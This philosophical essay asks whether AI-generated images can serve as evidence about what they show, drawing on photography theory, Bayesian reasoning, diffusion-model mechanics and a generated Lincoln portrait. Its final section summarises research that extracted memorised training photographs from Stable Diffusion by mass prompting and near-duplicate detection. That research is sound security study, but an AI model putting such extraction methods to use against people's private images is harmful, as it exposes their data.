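# What AI-generated images can tell us about the world they depict

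## What a photograph can show, and how a diffusion model makes a picture

A photograph is a picture made with light. A lens focuses light from a scene onto film or an electronic sensor, and chemistry or software turns the record into a visible picture. A generated image is a picture that a machine-learning model computes, entirely or in significant part. Most such models learn from large collections of captioned pictures, called training data, and then produce new pictures on request, usually from a short written description called a prompt. The results often look just like photographs.

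Courts, newspapers and scientists rely on photographs as evidence. Philosophers have asked since the nineteenth century what justifies this, and the same question now arises for generated images. Water in a real street helps to produce a photograph of a flood, whereas a model can generate an equally convincing picture of a flood that never happened. Whether the generated picture can still inform anyone about what it shows depends on what it means for a picture to inform, which philosophers have worked out most carefully in the debate about photographs.

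Two terms from that debate, depiction and referent, are easy to confuse. A picture depicts whatever it shows, whether or not the thing exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) includes as examples pictures of Pegasus and pictures that show a kind of thing but no particular member of that kind. A picture's referent is the actual thing, person or event that it is of, so a painting of Pegasus depicts a winged horse but has no referent.

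### Photographs as traces

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in *What Is a Sign?* (1894), sorted signs by what connects them to their objects. A likeness resembles its object. A symbol, such as most words, depends on usage. An index has a physical connection with its object, as a weathercock has with the wind or a footprint with a foot. Photographs resemble their objects, but Peirce also counted them as indices, because the resemblance arises from their having been "physically forced to correspond point by point to nature".

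The difference mattered to him because he thought pictures alone "can never convey the slightest information". In his example, a viewer can't tell from a drawing that suggests a wheel whether the draughtsman copied an actual wheel or made one up. Likewise, a viewer can't use a map to locate anything without a known landmark, a scale and a compass. But he allowed an exception. Someone who finds a new Arctic island could mark it on a map with no lettering, because the outlines of Iceland and Greenland are familiar and nobody is likely to draw them for any other place. In that case, the viewer's knowledge of the world turns a likeness into an index.

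The physical connection can be indirect. Peirce's 1873 manuscript *On the Nature of Signs* traces the link between a painted portrait and its sitter through the painter's mind. The sitter's appearance made an impression on the painter, which caused the painter to make that picture. Peirce also found a connection between a prediction and the event it foretells. The event cannot cause the prediction, but both can be effects of one earlier cause.

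Later writers mostly kept the idea that a photograph is like a footprint. Kaja Silverman, in *The Miracle of Analogy or The History of Photography*, sums up the usual argument: an analogue photograph is a trace in light of what stood before the camera, and so is evidence that the thing was real. The French critic Roland Barthes (1981) gave the idea its best-known form in *Camera lucida*, where he held that a photograph "is never distinguished from its referent" unless the viewer stops to reflect. According to the online essay *Roland Barthes' Camera*, he was writing shortly after his mother's death, about the photographs left in her apartment, and found that he "can never deny that the thing has been there". He called this the "That-has-been" of photography.

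Barthes's claim establishes only that something stood before the lens. The picture may still mislead a viewer about what it was. The philosopher Catharine Abell discusses such a case in *The Epistemic Value of Photographs* (2010). If the moon-landing photographs had come from a Hollywood studio, they would be faithful traces of the studio but poor evidence of a moon landing.

### Seeing through a photograph

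In *Transparent Pictures*, the American philosopher Kendall Walton (1984) proposed a more startling explanation of why people trust photographs. He held that photographs are transparent, meaning that we literally see the thing photographed when we look at one. In old family pictures, he wrote, we "see, quite literally, our dead relatives themselves". On his view, cameras let people see into the past, just as mirrors let them see round corners and telescopes let them see distant things.

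Walton's argument rests on a comparison with ordinary eyesight. What I see depends on what is there, and so does what a photograph shows. If your great-grandmother had smiled, the photograph of her would have looked different. Philosophers call this counterfactual dependence. A careful drawing could have it too, so Walton added that the dependence must not work through anybody's beliefs. (A further condition concerns the kinds of mistake viewers make.) He imagined an explorer who comes back from the jungle with pictures of a dinosaur. If the pictures are sketches, we rely on the explorer's belief that there was a dinosaur. If they are photographs, the animal would show up on the film whatever the explorer believed.

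Few philosophers accepted Walton's conclusion. Gregory Currie and Noël Carroll objected that seeing a thing involves knowing roughly where it is in relation to oneself, and that a photograph does not place its subject anywhere in the viewer's surroundings. Walton replied that if you look at a carnation through a long chain of mirrors at unknown angles, you see it even though you have no idea where it is. Cohen and Meskin, in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs* (2004), repaired the objection by placing the requirement on the process instead of the viewer's mind. They argued that the process must carry information about the object's position relative to the viewer, whether or not the viewer believes it. The mirrors meet this requirement because the image in the last one changes when the carnation moves. A photograph does not, because nothing in it changes when someone carries it across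 the room, although its subject now lies in a different direction. They applied the rule to live video as well, since someone could move the monitor twenty feet on a longer cable and get the same picture.

Other objections concern the dependence condition itself. According to Walton's *Looking Again through Photographs*, Edwin Martin pointed out that footprints and seismograph traces are made just as mechanically as photographs, yet nobody sees a foot or an earthquake through them. Currie imagined two clocks with linked hands, where looking at one would, by this condition, count as seeing the other. Walton replied that this dependence isn't rich enough, and that if it were, we would see the second clock through the first. René Jagnow's *The Particularity of Photographic Experience* (2023) discusses a case that challenges this reply, in which a machine scans a dog and prints an exact coloured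 copy. The copy depends on the dog in great detail, yet it seems wrong to say that a person looking at the copy sees the dog.

Jagnow agrees with the critics that looking at a photograph is not the same kind of state as seeing something face to face. He defends a narrower claim, that the experience of looking at a conventional photograph of a dog is still about the particular dog that stood in front of the camera. He leaves certain computer-generated images out of his argument.

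Whether photographs are transparent matters less to the question of evidence than the size of this dispute suggests. Abell observes that short-sighted and colour-blind people see things too, but their sight is a poor guide to some of what they look at. So even if Walton were right about transparency, we would still have to explain why photographs resemble good eyesight rather than bad.

### Information and reliability

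Cohen and Meskin offered such an explanation. They took its main idea from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who had adapted it from the mathematical theory of communication. If a working thermometer reads 72°F, the room is far more likely to be at 72°F than if the thermometer gave some other reading, and had the room been colder, the reading would have been lower. The thermometer therefore carries information about the room, whatever anyone believes. It carries none about a second room that is also at 72°F, because a change in that room would not affect the reading. Similarly, a picture carries information about a fact when the fact makes the picture more or less probable, so that the picture is a guide to the fact.

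On their account, photographs are useful because they carry information about how things look without carrying information about where those things are. A photograph can show us an object from another city or century, whereas we can see an object directly or in a mirror only when it is suitably placed.

An accurate portrait also carries information about its subject, so Cohen and Meskin appeal to the viewer to explain why people trust photographs more. People recognise photographs as a type of picture that generally carries information. They usually can't tell an accurate portrait from a flattering one, so they treat it as just another painting and discount it. *Photography and Its Epistemic Values*, Cohen and Meskin's later reply to a critic, compares this to asking a stranger about a dog named Fido. An honest, well-informed stranger is little help if you can't distinguish him from the frauds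 standing next to him. Trust in photographs therefore depends partly on history and habit, and would shrink if people could no longer tell which pictures are photographs.

Abell found this incomplete. A colour negative carries as much information about colour as the print does, but lawyers would never show a jury the negative, because the jurors could not read the colours off it. She therefore requires a picture to carry information in depictive form, meaning that it must depict the object as having the property it carries information about. Courtroom drawings raise a second difficulty, because viewers recognise them as a type and expect them to be roughly accurate, yet trust photographs more.

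Her own account measures the reliability of the process that makes a picture and the richness of the picture itself. A process is reliable when people are likely to form true beliefs about objects from the pictures it produces. A picture's richness is the amount of information it carries in depictive form. Someone who wants to know whether a galloping horse ever has all four hooves off the ground needs reliability more than richness, while a detective studying a crime scene needs plenty of both. A blurred photograph may come from a perfectly reliable process and still be nearly useless because it carries so little information.

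Abell argues that cameras are reliable because manufacturers build them to produce accurate pictures, which is presumably what customers want. Manufacturers could do otherwise, and some make lenses that distort shapes. Editing software makes digital photography less reliable when it allows easy, systematic alteration while keeping the picture's link to the scene. Retouching pixel by pixel is worse for the individual picture, because it breaks that link and the result is no longer purely photographic. Well before generated images were common, Abell concluded that "the epistemic future of photographs is by no means assured".

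Diarmuid Costello's *What's So New about the “New” Theory of Photography?* (2017) gives good reason to think that computation alone does not stop an image from being a photograph. Exposing a sensor to light produces electrical charges, which a camera must record as code and then process before there is any picture. Different software could output the same code as sound. Every digital photograph is therefore partly computed, and it is photographic because its causal history includes a recording of light.

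Recording light from a scene is not enough to make a photograph, though. In the symposium that Abell, Atencia-Linares and colleagues (2018) published as *The New Theory of Photography*, Abell imagines the painter Gerhard Richter projecting a photograph of Cologne cathedral onto a canvas, painting it in, smearing the result into a grey blur, and then painting the cathedral again from memory. Recorded light from the cathedral played a part in making the canvas, but the result is not a photograph. Abell's explanation is that memory is a poor channel for information. She proposes that a photograph must carry information from the recorded light through a type of channel that does this effectively. Tracing a projected slide might qualify. She admits that it is hard to say how effective the channel must be without drawing an arbitrary line.

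Daniel Cavedon-Taylor (2013) argues in *Photographically based knowledge* that photographs give perceptual knowledge, while handmade pictures give testimonial knowledge, which we gain when a person who knows something says or draws it. Robert Hopkins, in *Factive Pictorial Experience*, describes a similar analogy, in which a drawing is like the word of a reliable informant and a photograph works somewhat like perception.

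The contrast fits Walton's explorer well, but it is less clear in some other cases. Abell cites experiments in which a visual illusion makes two disks of equal size look unequal, yet people who reach for them open finger and thumb to the correct width. Perhaps a skilled draughtsman's hand can likewise follow what the eye takes in without the draughtsman first forming a belief about it. Conversely, photographers who correct colours in the darkroom rely on their own judgement, and a colour-blind one will get them wrong.

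Independence from belief is not enough to make a picture good evidence of a scene, because the picture also has to depend on the scene. Abell notes that an absent-minded doodle of a crime scene may owe nothing to the doodler's beliefs, yet no detective would want it. A diffusion model's output can also be free of any painter's mistaken opinion about a scene, but that alone gives us little reason to trust what it shows.

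### Evidence in numbers

How much a picture should move someone's opinion is a question for probability theory. Write H for a claim, such as "Mill Street is flooded", and E for the evidence, here the arrival of a picture that shows Mill Street under water. P(H) is the probability of the claim before the picture arrives, its prior probability. P(H | E) is its probability given the picture. Bayes' rule connects them:

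P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)]

In words: take the probability of getting this picture if the claim is true, weight it by how probable the claim was already, and divide by the total probability of getting this picture at all. The rule is easier to use in the form of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

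The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the picture if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The picture is evidence for the claim if the ratio is above 1, evidence against it if the ratio is below 1, and no evidence either way if the ratio is 1.

Suppose a fixed street camera has a 0.9 probability of producing a picture that appears to show flooding if the street is flooded, since darkness or a dirty lens sometimes hides the water. If the street is dry, the probability is 0.01, perhaps because low sun on wet tarmac can look like standing water. Such a picture is therefore 0.9 / 0.01 = 90 times as likely if the street is flooded as if it is dry. If a resident thought after a night of rain that there was a 10 per cent chance of flooding, the picture raises the odds from 1:9 to 10:1, a probability of about 91 per cent. In a drought,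 with a starting chance of one in a thousand, the same picture raises the probability only to about 8 per cent. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but in the drought the picture is still more likely to be misleading than correct.

In their thermometer example, Cohen and Meskin compare the probability of the fact given the reading with its probability given some other reading. The likelihood ratio instead compares the probability of the sign if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. Whenever one comparison comes out equal, so does the other, so a picture with a likelihood ratio of 1 carries no information about the claim. In this sense, a picture carries information about a claim only when it is evidence for or against it, and vice versa.

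Knowing something may require more than a high probability of being right. One proposed condition is sensitivity, which says that you know a claim only if you would not believe it by the same method if it were false. The resident's belief does well on this condition, because if Mill Street had been dry, the camera would almost certainly have shown a dry street and the resident would have believed it was dry. A belief based on the explorer's sketches can fail the condition, because an explorer who mistook a fallen tree for a dinosaur would have drawn a dinosaur even though none was there.

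### How a diffusion model makes a picture

To a computer, a picture is a long list of numbers. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 786,432 numbers. Almost every possible list of that length looks like television static, and only a tiny fraction look like a street, a face or anything else recognisable. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from pictures. It makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step.

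Training begins by spoiling good pictures. Take a training picture x₀ and a list ε of random numbers of the same length, drawn from a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1. The noisy version at level t is:

x_t = √a_t × x₀ + √(1 − a_t) × ε

The number a_t sets how much of the picture remains. It falls from almost 1 at the lowest noise level to almost 0 at the highest, often across a thousand levels. The square roots keep the spread of the values about the same at every level. If a_t = 0.64, the mixture is 0.8 of the picture plus 0.6 of the noise, so a dot with value 0.5 and a noise value of −1 becomes 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

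Next comes a neural network, a large adjustable formula with millions or billions of internal numbers called weights. It receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise, written ε̂. Because the training program added the noise itself, it can check the answer. It computes the squared difference

‖ε − ε̂‖²

and nudges the weights so that the difference shrinks a little. Then it picks another picture, another level and fresh noise, and does this again, many millions of times.

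Estimating noise can teach a network about streets because the same noisy picture could have come from many different clean pictures, each with its own noise. The network can estimate the noise well only if its weights reflect which clean pictures are common in the training data and which are rare. Under a squared-error score, the best output is the average of all the noise patterns that could have produced the noisy picture, weighted by how probable each one is. Up to a scale factor, this average also gives the direction in which the noisy picture would have to change to become more probable. So a network trained to estimate noise also learns approximately where pictures lie among all possible lists of numbers.

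Making a new picture runs the process backwards. The program draws a list of pure noise and hands it to the network, which outputs its estimate ε̂. Rearranging the first formula gives a guess at a clean picture:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) × ε̂) / √a_t

The first guess is a blur, since at that stage nearly any picture in the training data is still a candidate. The program therefore goes only a small way towards it, mixing the guess with the estimated noise again at the next lower level:

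x_(t−1) = √a_(t−1) × x̂₀ + √(1 − a_(t−1)) × ε̂

The model repeats this, commonly for a few dozen steps, making a new estimate each time. The broad layout settles first, then shapes, then textures such as ripples on water. Some versions also add a little fresh noise at every step. In the version described above, the starting noise is the only source of randomness, so the same starting noise and prompt give the same picture.

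The prompt steers through the captions. A separate program turns the text into numbers, and the network has learned, from captioned pictures, how its estimate should differ when those numbers accompany the noise. Most systems then exaggerate the effect. They compute one estimate with the prompt and one without, and go beyond the difference between the two:

ε̂ = ε̂(no prompt) + w × [ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(no prompt)]

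With w set to 1, the model simply follows the prompt. Developers usually set it higher, which makes the pictures match the words more closely and vary less. The output then leans towards the typical, so it is skewed even as a survey of the training pictures with that caption.

Many systems remove noise from a compressed version of the picture, then expand that version into the full picture. Some generators produce a picture piece by piece without using noise, much as a language model produces text. These generators also draw their pictures from what training has made probable.

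That is why the result is a sample from a learned prior, the model's built-in expectation of what pictures look like before it takes any measurement into account. The term comes from Bayes' rule, so it is easy to confuse the model's prior, which is about pictures, with the resident's, which is about Mill Street this morning. Given the words "flooded street", the model's prior makes some arrangements of colour much more probable than others. It can be an excellent prior, producing pictures with reflections in the right places and water at a plausible height against the doors. The program draws one picture from it, and another draw would show a different street.

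### The same street, generated

Suppose someone who doesn't know the state of Mill Street types "flooded street" into such a model, and the model returns a convincing picture of a flood 98 times in 100. The probability of a flood picture is 0.98 whether or not Mill Street is flooded, because the street's condition doesn't affect the weights, the prompt or the starting noise. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.98 = 1, so a resident who put the chance of a flood at 10 per cent before seeing the picture should keep the same estimate afterwards.

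Improving the model so that it makes sharper, more realistic floods does not make its pictures better evidence, because the top and the bottom of the fraction rise by the same amount. Making a thousand pictures does not help either, since each one multiplies the odds by 1. A belief based on the picture is also not sensitive, because a person who believed in the flood because of it would have believed in it for the same reason had the street been dry. Realism can cause a mistake, though. A resident who takes the generated picture for the street camera's will multiply the odds by 90 and go from 10 per cent to 91 per cent without having learned anything about the street.

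A picture is evidence for a claim only if the truth of the claim affects the probability of getting that picture. The detachment challenge, in its simplest form, is that generated images don't meet this condition. A generated image of a flooded street comes from weights, a prompt and random noise. Whether the street is under water today affects none of these, so the image is no evidence that it is.

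The argument is valid, so a person who wants to resist it in a given case has to find something in the making of the picture that did depend on the subject. The prompt might have depended on it. If a woman standing knee-deep in Mill Street types "flooded street" because of what she sees, and would have typed something else on a dry day, then her picture depends on the street through her mind, as Peirce's portrait depended on its sitter through the painter's, and viewers are relying on her word. The model might also have received a blurred frame from the street camera. The training data might include photographs of Mill Street, but those could only be evidence of what the street looked like before training ended.

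## A generated portrait of Abraham Lincoln

More than a hundred photographs of Abraham Lincoln survive, and copies are all over the web. A model trained on web data has therefore learned from many pictures of his face, and a portrait it generates may depend on how he looked. In *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, P.D. Magnus (2023) used such a portrait to test Walton's idea that we literally see people through photographs of them. He typed "Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat; portrait; historically accurate" into a version of Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, and kept the first picture it produced. The face is recognisably Lincoln's. The hat disappointed Magnus, who could make out only a pom-pom or a glow at the back of the head.

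Lincoln suits the test because so many people know his face from photographs. In 1896 the philosopher William James used Lincoln's existence and his portraits in *McClure's Magazine* as an example of something nobody could disbelieve at will. The magazine had recently printed photographs of Lincoln with Ida Tarbell's biography. Magnus suggests that George Washington came less readily to James's mind because only paintings and sculptures of him exist.

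### Why the portrait resembles a photograph

Magnus argues that the generated portrait, like a photograph on Walton's account, does not depend on anyone's beliefs about its subject. He supplied only a name, and the program generated the face. If he had wrongly believed that Lincoln had a snub nose, the same prompt with the same starting noise would have produced the same face.

The face also seems to depend on Lincoln. If he had lost his nose as a boy but still become president and sat for as many photographers, the photographs in the training data would show the injury, and the nose in the generated portrait would probably look different. The chain from Lincoln to the portrait is long, but so is the chain behind some pictures that nobody objects to. The picture of the young Lincoln in *McClure's* was a printed reproduction of a photograph of a daguerreotype, an early photograph on a metal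 plate. Anyone who thinks we see Lincoln in the daguerreotype should think we see him in the magazine too.

So it looks as if a person who sees Lincoln in a photograph also sees him in the generated portrait. Magnus thinks this conclusion is wrong but finds it surprisingly hard to refute.

Magnus argues that even if the portrait is a picture of Lincoln in the way the head on a penny is, it could still have a mechanical link to him, since many photographs are pictures in that sense too.

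Another reply appeals to the user's choices. People often generate several pictures, pick one, feed it back in with a revised prompt, and repeat until they like the result, which by then depends a good deal on their own beliefs and attitudes. Magnus accepts this about pictures made that way, but he had kept the first one he generated. An earlier post on his blog, *Can AI let me see Karl Marx?*, adds that photographers also take many shots and show only a few, so if choosing were enough to break the mechanical link, much of photography would fail Walton's test.

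The engineers who built the model had beliefs about algorithms, data sets and computing power that affected the picture, but their beliefs about Lincoln mattered no more than Magnus's did. A reader of the blog post suggested that the beliefs of the people who label training pictures matter more, and Magnus agreed that this seemed right. Somebody had to believe that the man in the photographs was Lincoln for the model to connect the face with the name. But the photographs still determine what the face looks like.

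One could also deny that the portrait depends on Lincoln's face at all. Magnus admits that nobody could match points on the face to pixels in the portrait, as one could with a photograph, but he finds the denial implausible because of the nose. He also admits that the training data probably includes paintings and drawings of Lincoln, which add a small human element. He replies that someone could build a generator that learned only from photographs, and the puzzle would return.

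A generated portrait of Washington depends on him only through painters and sculptors, so by Walton's standard it belongs with paintings, even though the same model makes it in the same way as a portrait of Lincoln. Lincoln's case is mixed because web pictures labeled with his name include cartoons, statues and actors in costume as well as photographs, and all of these may have influenced his generated face.

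The model's learned prior also pulls unusual features towards ordinary ones. If Lincoln had been missing his nose, a model trained on hundreds of copies of his photographs would probably reproduce that, but if the web held only three photographs of a man without a nose, the model might well add one.

### Mistakes that turn on words

The reply Magnus accepts comes from a neglected part of Walton's essay. Walton imagined a machine that takes in light from a scene and prints a description of it in words. The description depends on the scene and not on any artist's beliefs, yet a person who reads it does not see the scene. So Walton thought that seeing must require something more, and he looked for it in the kinds of mistakes people make.

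Magnus quotes the passage in a later post, *AI can't let me see Karl Marx*. Someone who relies on a verbal description may mistake a house for a horse, whereas someone who looks at the things themselves, or at pictures of them, is more likely to mistake a house for a barn. Cohen and Meskin state the condition more generally, saying that things people confuse in photographs tend to be really similar. The condition would also explain why nobody sees an earthquake through the trace of a seismograph, an example that one of Walton's critics had raised against him. A passing lorry can leave a similar trace even though it looks nothing like an earthquake.

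An image generator is roughly Walton's machine in reverse. It turns words into pictures, so it can make mistakes about words, such as producing fruit when asked for an orange colour scheme. When Magnus changed only the name in his prompt, to "Ehbruham Lynkon", he got a man who did not look much like Lincoln and wore a more conspicuous hat. Another generator, Midjourney, reliably returned pictures that looked like Karl Marx when he asked for Karl Marx, but when he asked for "karl marks" it returned a street scene, a jar of ointment, a bird on a door knob and a scruffy man in glasses.

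A photograph can lead a viewer to mistake Lincoln for a man who looks like him. A generated portrait can cause the same mistake, but it can also go wrong because one word looks or sounds like another. Magnus concludes that generated images are less transparent than photographs, without deciding whether photographs are fully transparent. Paintings fail the test about beliefs but pass the one about mistakes, because people confuse a painted cat with a puppy and not with a cot. The Lincoln portrait has the opposite results.

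This argument has a gap. In Walton's example, the person who reads the description makes the mistake. Someone who looks at the Lincoln portrait can make only ordinary visual mistakes, such as taking Lincoln for an actor in a false beard. The verbal mistake happens earlier, when the program turns the prompt into a picture.

Seeing a photograph can also depend on words. In a footnote to *Can AI let me see Karl Marx?*, Magnus remarks that he found his photograph of Marx by typing the name into an image search, so a pattern-matching machine retrieved that picture in response to a phrase too. A misspelling might have returned a photograph of somebody else.

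I think Magnus's reply survives this, because search terms only select a photograph that already exists. Light from a real man's face shaped that photograph, so a bad search turns up a photograph of a different real man. A prompt affects the shape of the face itself, and the face that came from "Ehbruham Lynkon" probably never belonged to anyone.

### Models that correct spelling or start from a picture

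Many current generators first pass a prompt through a language model, which will usually identify "Ehbruham Lynkon" as a misspelling of Abraham Lincoln. Magnus's example therefore usually won't work on these generators, but the picture still depends on the words in the prompt. For example, a system that corrects "Karl Marks" to "Karl Marx" will show the philosopher to a user who wanted a picture of a real man named Karl Marks.

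Shared names cause similar trouble. The president's grandfather, who died in 1786, was also called Abraham Lincoln. Someone researching the grandfather who types only the name will get the president. The shared name is enough to explain that mistake, whether or not the two men looked alike. A more capable system makes such mistakes less often, but they still come from the words in the prompt.

Picture input weakens the argument more. Suppose a user uploads the 1861 photograph of Lincoln that Magnus reproduces and asks a model to add a funny hat. The name no longer determines whose face appears, so a misspelling cannot change it. If the user uploads the wrong photograph, it may be because the other man looks like Lincoln, which is the kind of mistake people make when looking at things. At least for the face, this picture passes both of Walton's tests.

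Magnus can easily accept this result. He discusses a photograph of Lincoln with a cut-out photograph of a hat pasted onto it, and treats the Lincoln part and the hat part as separate mechanical records that together may mislead someone about what Lincoln wore. An edited upload is similar if the model leaves the face unchanged. But many models redraw the whole picture, so some of the face may come from the upload and some from the learned prior.

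A small model could learn only from photographs of Lincoln, without captions, and generate a new face from noise whenever someone presses a button. Nobody's beliefs about Lincoln would shape the face, and there would be no words to misread. This would satisfy both of Walton's tests, but it would still be strange to say that the person who presses the button sees Lincoln.

So the test about mistakes gives the right answer for Magnus's prompt, but it doesn't identify everything that separates generated portraits from photographs. Another difference is that a photograph depends on Lincoln as he was in front of one camera at one moment. The portrait from the button depends on him through all the photographs at once, and he may never have looked exactly like it.

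### The face, the hat and the occasion

A generated portrait of Lincoln can be evidence about him even if nobody sees him through it. Someone who has never seen a picture of Lincoln might think there is a 5 per cent chance that he wore a beard without a moustache as president. A good model might show that beard in 90 per cent of its portraits of him if he did wear one, and in 3 per cent if he did not. With these illustrative numbers, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.03 = 30, so seeing the beard in a portrait would move her odds from 1:19 to 30:19, a probability of about 61 per cent. Her belief would also be fairly sensitive, because if Lincoln had been clean-shaven throughout his presidency, the photographs would have been different and the model would probably have shown her a clean-shaven man.

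This is weaker evidence than a photograph would give her. Ten more portraits from the same model would add less than ten times as much, because they all come from the same weights. If people had attached Lincoln's name to the wrong man's photographs, all the portraits would be wrong. A historian who already has the photographs would learn almost nothing from the portrait (its likelihood ratio given the photographs is about 1), because its information about Lincoln's face came from them or from paintings and drawings of him.

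The fine details of a generated portrait are much less reliable than its general look. Walton observed that photographs include mundane details such as facial warts whether or not anyone cares about them. Lincoln had a mole on his right cheek, but a model may put it on the left or leave it out. Some training programs randomly flip pictures from left to right to vary their data, and daguerreotypes normally reverse their subjects. A viewer who wants to know which cheek had the mole should use a photograph, after checking whether it is reversed.

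The portrait is useless as evidence about the hat, because the prompt asked for one. A model prompted with "in a funny hat" will tend to draw a funny hat whatever Lincoln wore, so the likelihood ratio is very close to 1. (It might be slightly higher, since a famous photograph of Lincoln in a pom-pom hat would have made the model a little more likely to draw one.) The words "historically accurate" do not help, because they steer the model towards pictures with similar captions, and nothing checks the hat against the historical record.

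If the model had drawn a tall black hat without the prompt mentioning one, the hat would be some evidence of what Lincoln wore, because it would reflect the pictures people associate with him. But it might come from cartoons and costume parties as much as from photographs.

The generated portrait isn't evidence about any particular occasion either, because Lincoln never sat for it, whereas the 1861 photograph records the light and the coat he wore at an actual sitting. The generated portrait can also mislead people about dates. Lincoln grew his beard after he won the 1860 election, but someone who wanted to see how he looked when he debated Stephen Douglas in 1858 could easily get a portrait with a beard, because the bearded photographs are the famous ones.

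A prompt can name a date from which no photographs exist. In *AI, Photography and the Battle for Reality*, Ritchin (2025) shows a picture he generated in 2023 from a prompt for a photograph of a Berlin street scene in 1815. The oldest surviving photograph from a camera dates from the 1820s, so anything the model used for the street came from later photographs, or from paintings and prints.

A viewer can't tell from the picture which of its parts have support. A prompt for the president's grandfather would produce a face just as sharp as the president's, although photography did not exist in the grandfather's lifetime. The viewer has to know from some other source that the model learned from many photographs of the person shown. That is a safe assumption for Lincoln but not for most people, and a viewer who can't tell which faces are based on many photographs has little reason to trust any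 particular one.

### Does the picture depict Lincoln?

Anyone can recognise Lincoln in the portrait, but that is not enough to make it a picture of him. Newall (2011) explains why with two examples in *Pictures and the Standard of Correctness*. He can see a friend's face in a portrait by the Renaissance painter Pontormo, but Pontormo did not depict the friend. People can also see objects in a stain on a wall, which depicts nothing.

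The philosopher Richard Wollheim dealt with such cases by adding a standard of correctness, a rule that separates what a picture shows from what viewers happen to see in it. His standard is the maker's intention, so a surface depicts a thing if and only if viewers can see the thing in it and the maker intended them to.

Newall accepts this for handmade pictures but not for photographs. Someone who sets off a camera by accident still gets a photograph of whatever was in front of the lens, so the standard for photographs is the subject's presence before the camera. He explains both standards by a single rule, that what a picture depicts depends on the information its method of manufacture can reliably convey. Painting and drawing reliably convey what their makers intend, and cameras reliably convey what was in front of them.

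Newall's discussion also shows that an image can carry information about something it doesn't depict. Michelangelo painted the Libyan Sibyl on the Sistine Chapel ceiling from drawings of a male model. The fresco probably carries some information about that man's body, but it depicts the Sibyl, and it would be absurd to say that it depicts him.

Magnus's portrait passes Wollheim's test because viewers can see Lincoln in it and Magnus meant them to. In *Deepfakes and depiction*, Pierini (2023) defends this approach for deepfakes, which are videos and pictures that learning algorithms alter or generate. He argues that a deepfake depicts its subject only to the extent that its creator intends it to, because creators have roughly the same control over the result as people who draw or paint.

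If intention decides what the portrait depicts, it helps to ask about each part of the content separately. *The Standard of Correctness and the Ontology of Depiction* (Terrone 2020) divides a picture's standard of correctness into four parts: the kind of thing the picture shows, the individual, the features viewers should ascribe to that individual, and the standpoint. The standpoint is the place and time of the scene, and whether it belongs to the actual world or a fictional one.

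The prompt determines that the portrait shows Lincoln wearing a funny hat. The user probably did not intend any particular place or date. The scene is best understood as fictional, so a viewer who thinks it is set in the 1860s is wrong about the standpoint, even if they correctly identify Lincoln.

Intention is a problematic test of whether a picture depicts Lincoln when the user did not have him in mind. A user might type "tall, thin American lawyer with a chin beard, 1860s" and get a face that everyone recognises as Lincoln's. Or a script might send random words to a generator and produce a picture that looks exactly like him. Many people would say that both are pictures of Lincoln, though nobody intended them to be.

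Masotti (2026), in *Depiction and synthetic images*, argues that AI-generated images are strong counterexamples to the view that depiction requires a relevant intention. He sees three possible responses and finds none satisfactory.

One response is to drop intention from the theory. Masotti objects that theories without intention, which already had problems, also face serious counterexamples from generated images. Such counterexamples are easy to imagine. If resemblance is enough, then the man generated from "Ehbruham Lynkon" depicts any living person who happens to look like him, just as the Pontormo portrait would depict Newall's friend. If a picture depicts whatever its information came from, a generated face might depict many people whose photographs helped to shape it, and Michelangelo's fresco would depict the male model. Newall's own rule might do better, but applying it would require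 a settled answer to what image generators reliably convey, and that seems to differ between Lincoln and his grandfather.

Another response still appeals to intention but changes whose intention counts, or how it counts. Masotti considers several versions and doubts that any of them is plausible. One version appeals to the developers, who presumably intend the model to depict whatever the prompt describes. Robert Hopkins similarly proposed that the designer of a camera intends it to depict whatever it is pointing at. Newall objected that viewers understand photographs without knowing anything about a designer's intentions, and that accidental photographs would mean the same to us if the designer had intended something else.

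Another possibility is that the user's later choice makes the picture depict Lincoln. Someone who picks one of the overnight pictures and posts it as a portrait of Lincoln intends people to see Lincoln in it. On this view, though, the picture depicted nobody until she chose it, and the copies nobody opened still depict nobody.

The remaining response is that generated images do not depict anything. Magnus came close to this view in *Can AI let me see Karl Marx?*, where he suggested that a photograph is of Marx, a painted portrait is about Marx, and a generated image merely resembles him, though he said he wasn't sure he was happy with this.

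The view that generated images depict nothing avoids the counterexamples, and it still allows the Lincoln portrait to serve as evidence. A person who knows the prompt could learn something about Lincoln's beard from the portrait, much as she could learn about Michelangelo's model from the Sibyl. Masotti objects that the view has counterintuitive consequences, including for ethics. A woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake, for example, will say that it is a picture of her, and that this is a large part of what is wrong with it. If generated images depict nothing, her complaint needs a different explanation.

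## A training photograph recovered from a model

The generated portrait of Lincoln drew on many photographs and probably matched none of them. Sometimes, though, a model reproduces a single training photograph almost exactly, which researchers call memorisation. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, recovered more than a hundred such copies from Stable Diffusion. One came from the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist. The model returned the portrait from her Wikipedia page, which was in the training data with the caption "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz".

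To decide what counts as a copy, they used a distance between two pictures:

√[ Σ (a_i − b_i)² / d ]

Here a_i and b_i are matching values in the two pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the number of values. The generated portrait of Lotz lies 0.031 from the photograph, so a typical value is off by about 3 per cent of the full range. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG file changes it by about 0.02. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* counts anything within 0.15 as a copy.

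To find the copies, the researchers first looked for near-duplicates among the 160 million training pictures, because they expected a model to memorise pictures that occur many times in its training data. They compared the pictures using CLIP, a program that turns each picture into a list of 512 numbers and gives similar pictures similar lists. They then generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures, 175 million images in all.

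Different starting noise normally gives different pictures, so if ten or more of the 500 images for a caption were nearly identical, the model was probably reproducing something it had memorized. Plain grey backgrounds caused false matches at first, so the researchers cut each image into 16 tiles and judged two images by the tiles that differed most. They then compared the nearly identical images with the training data.

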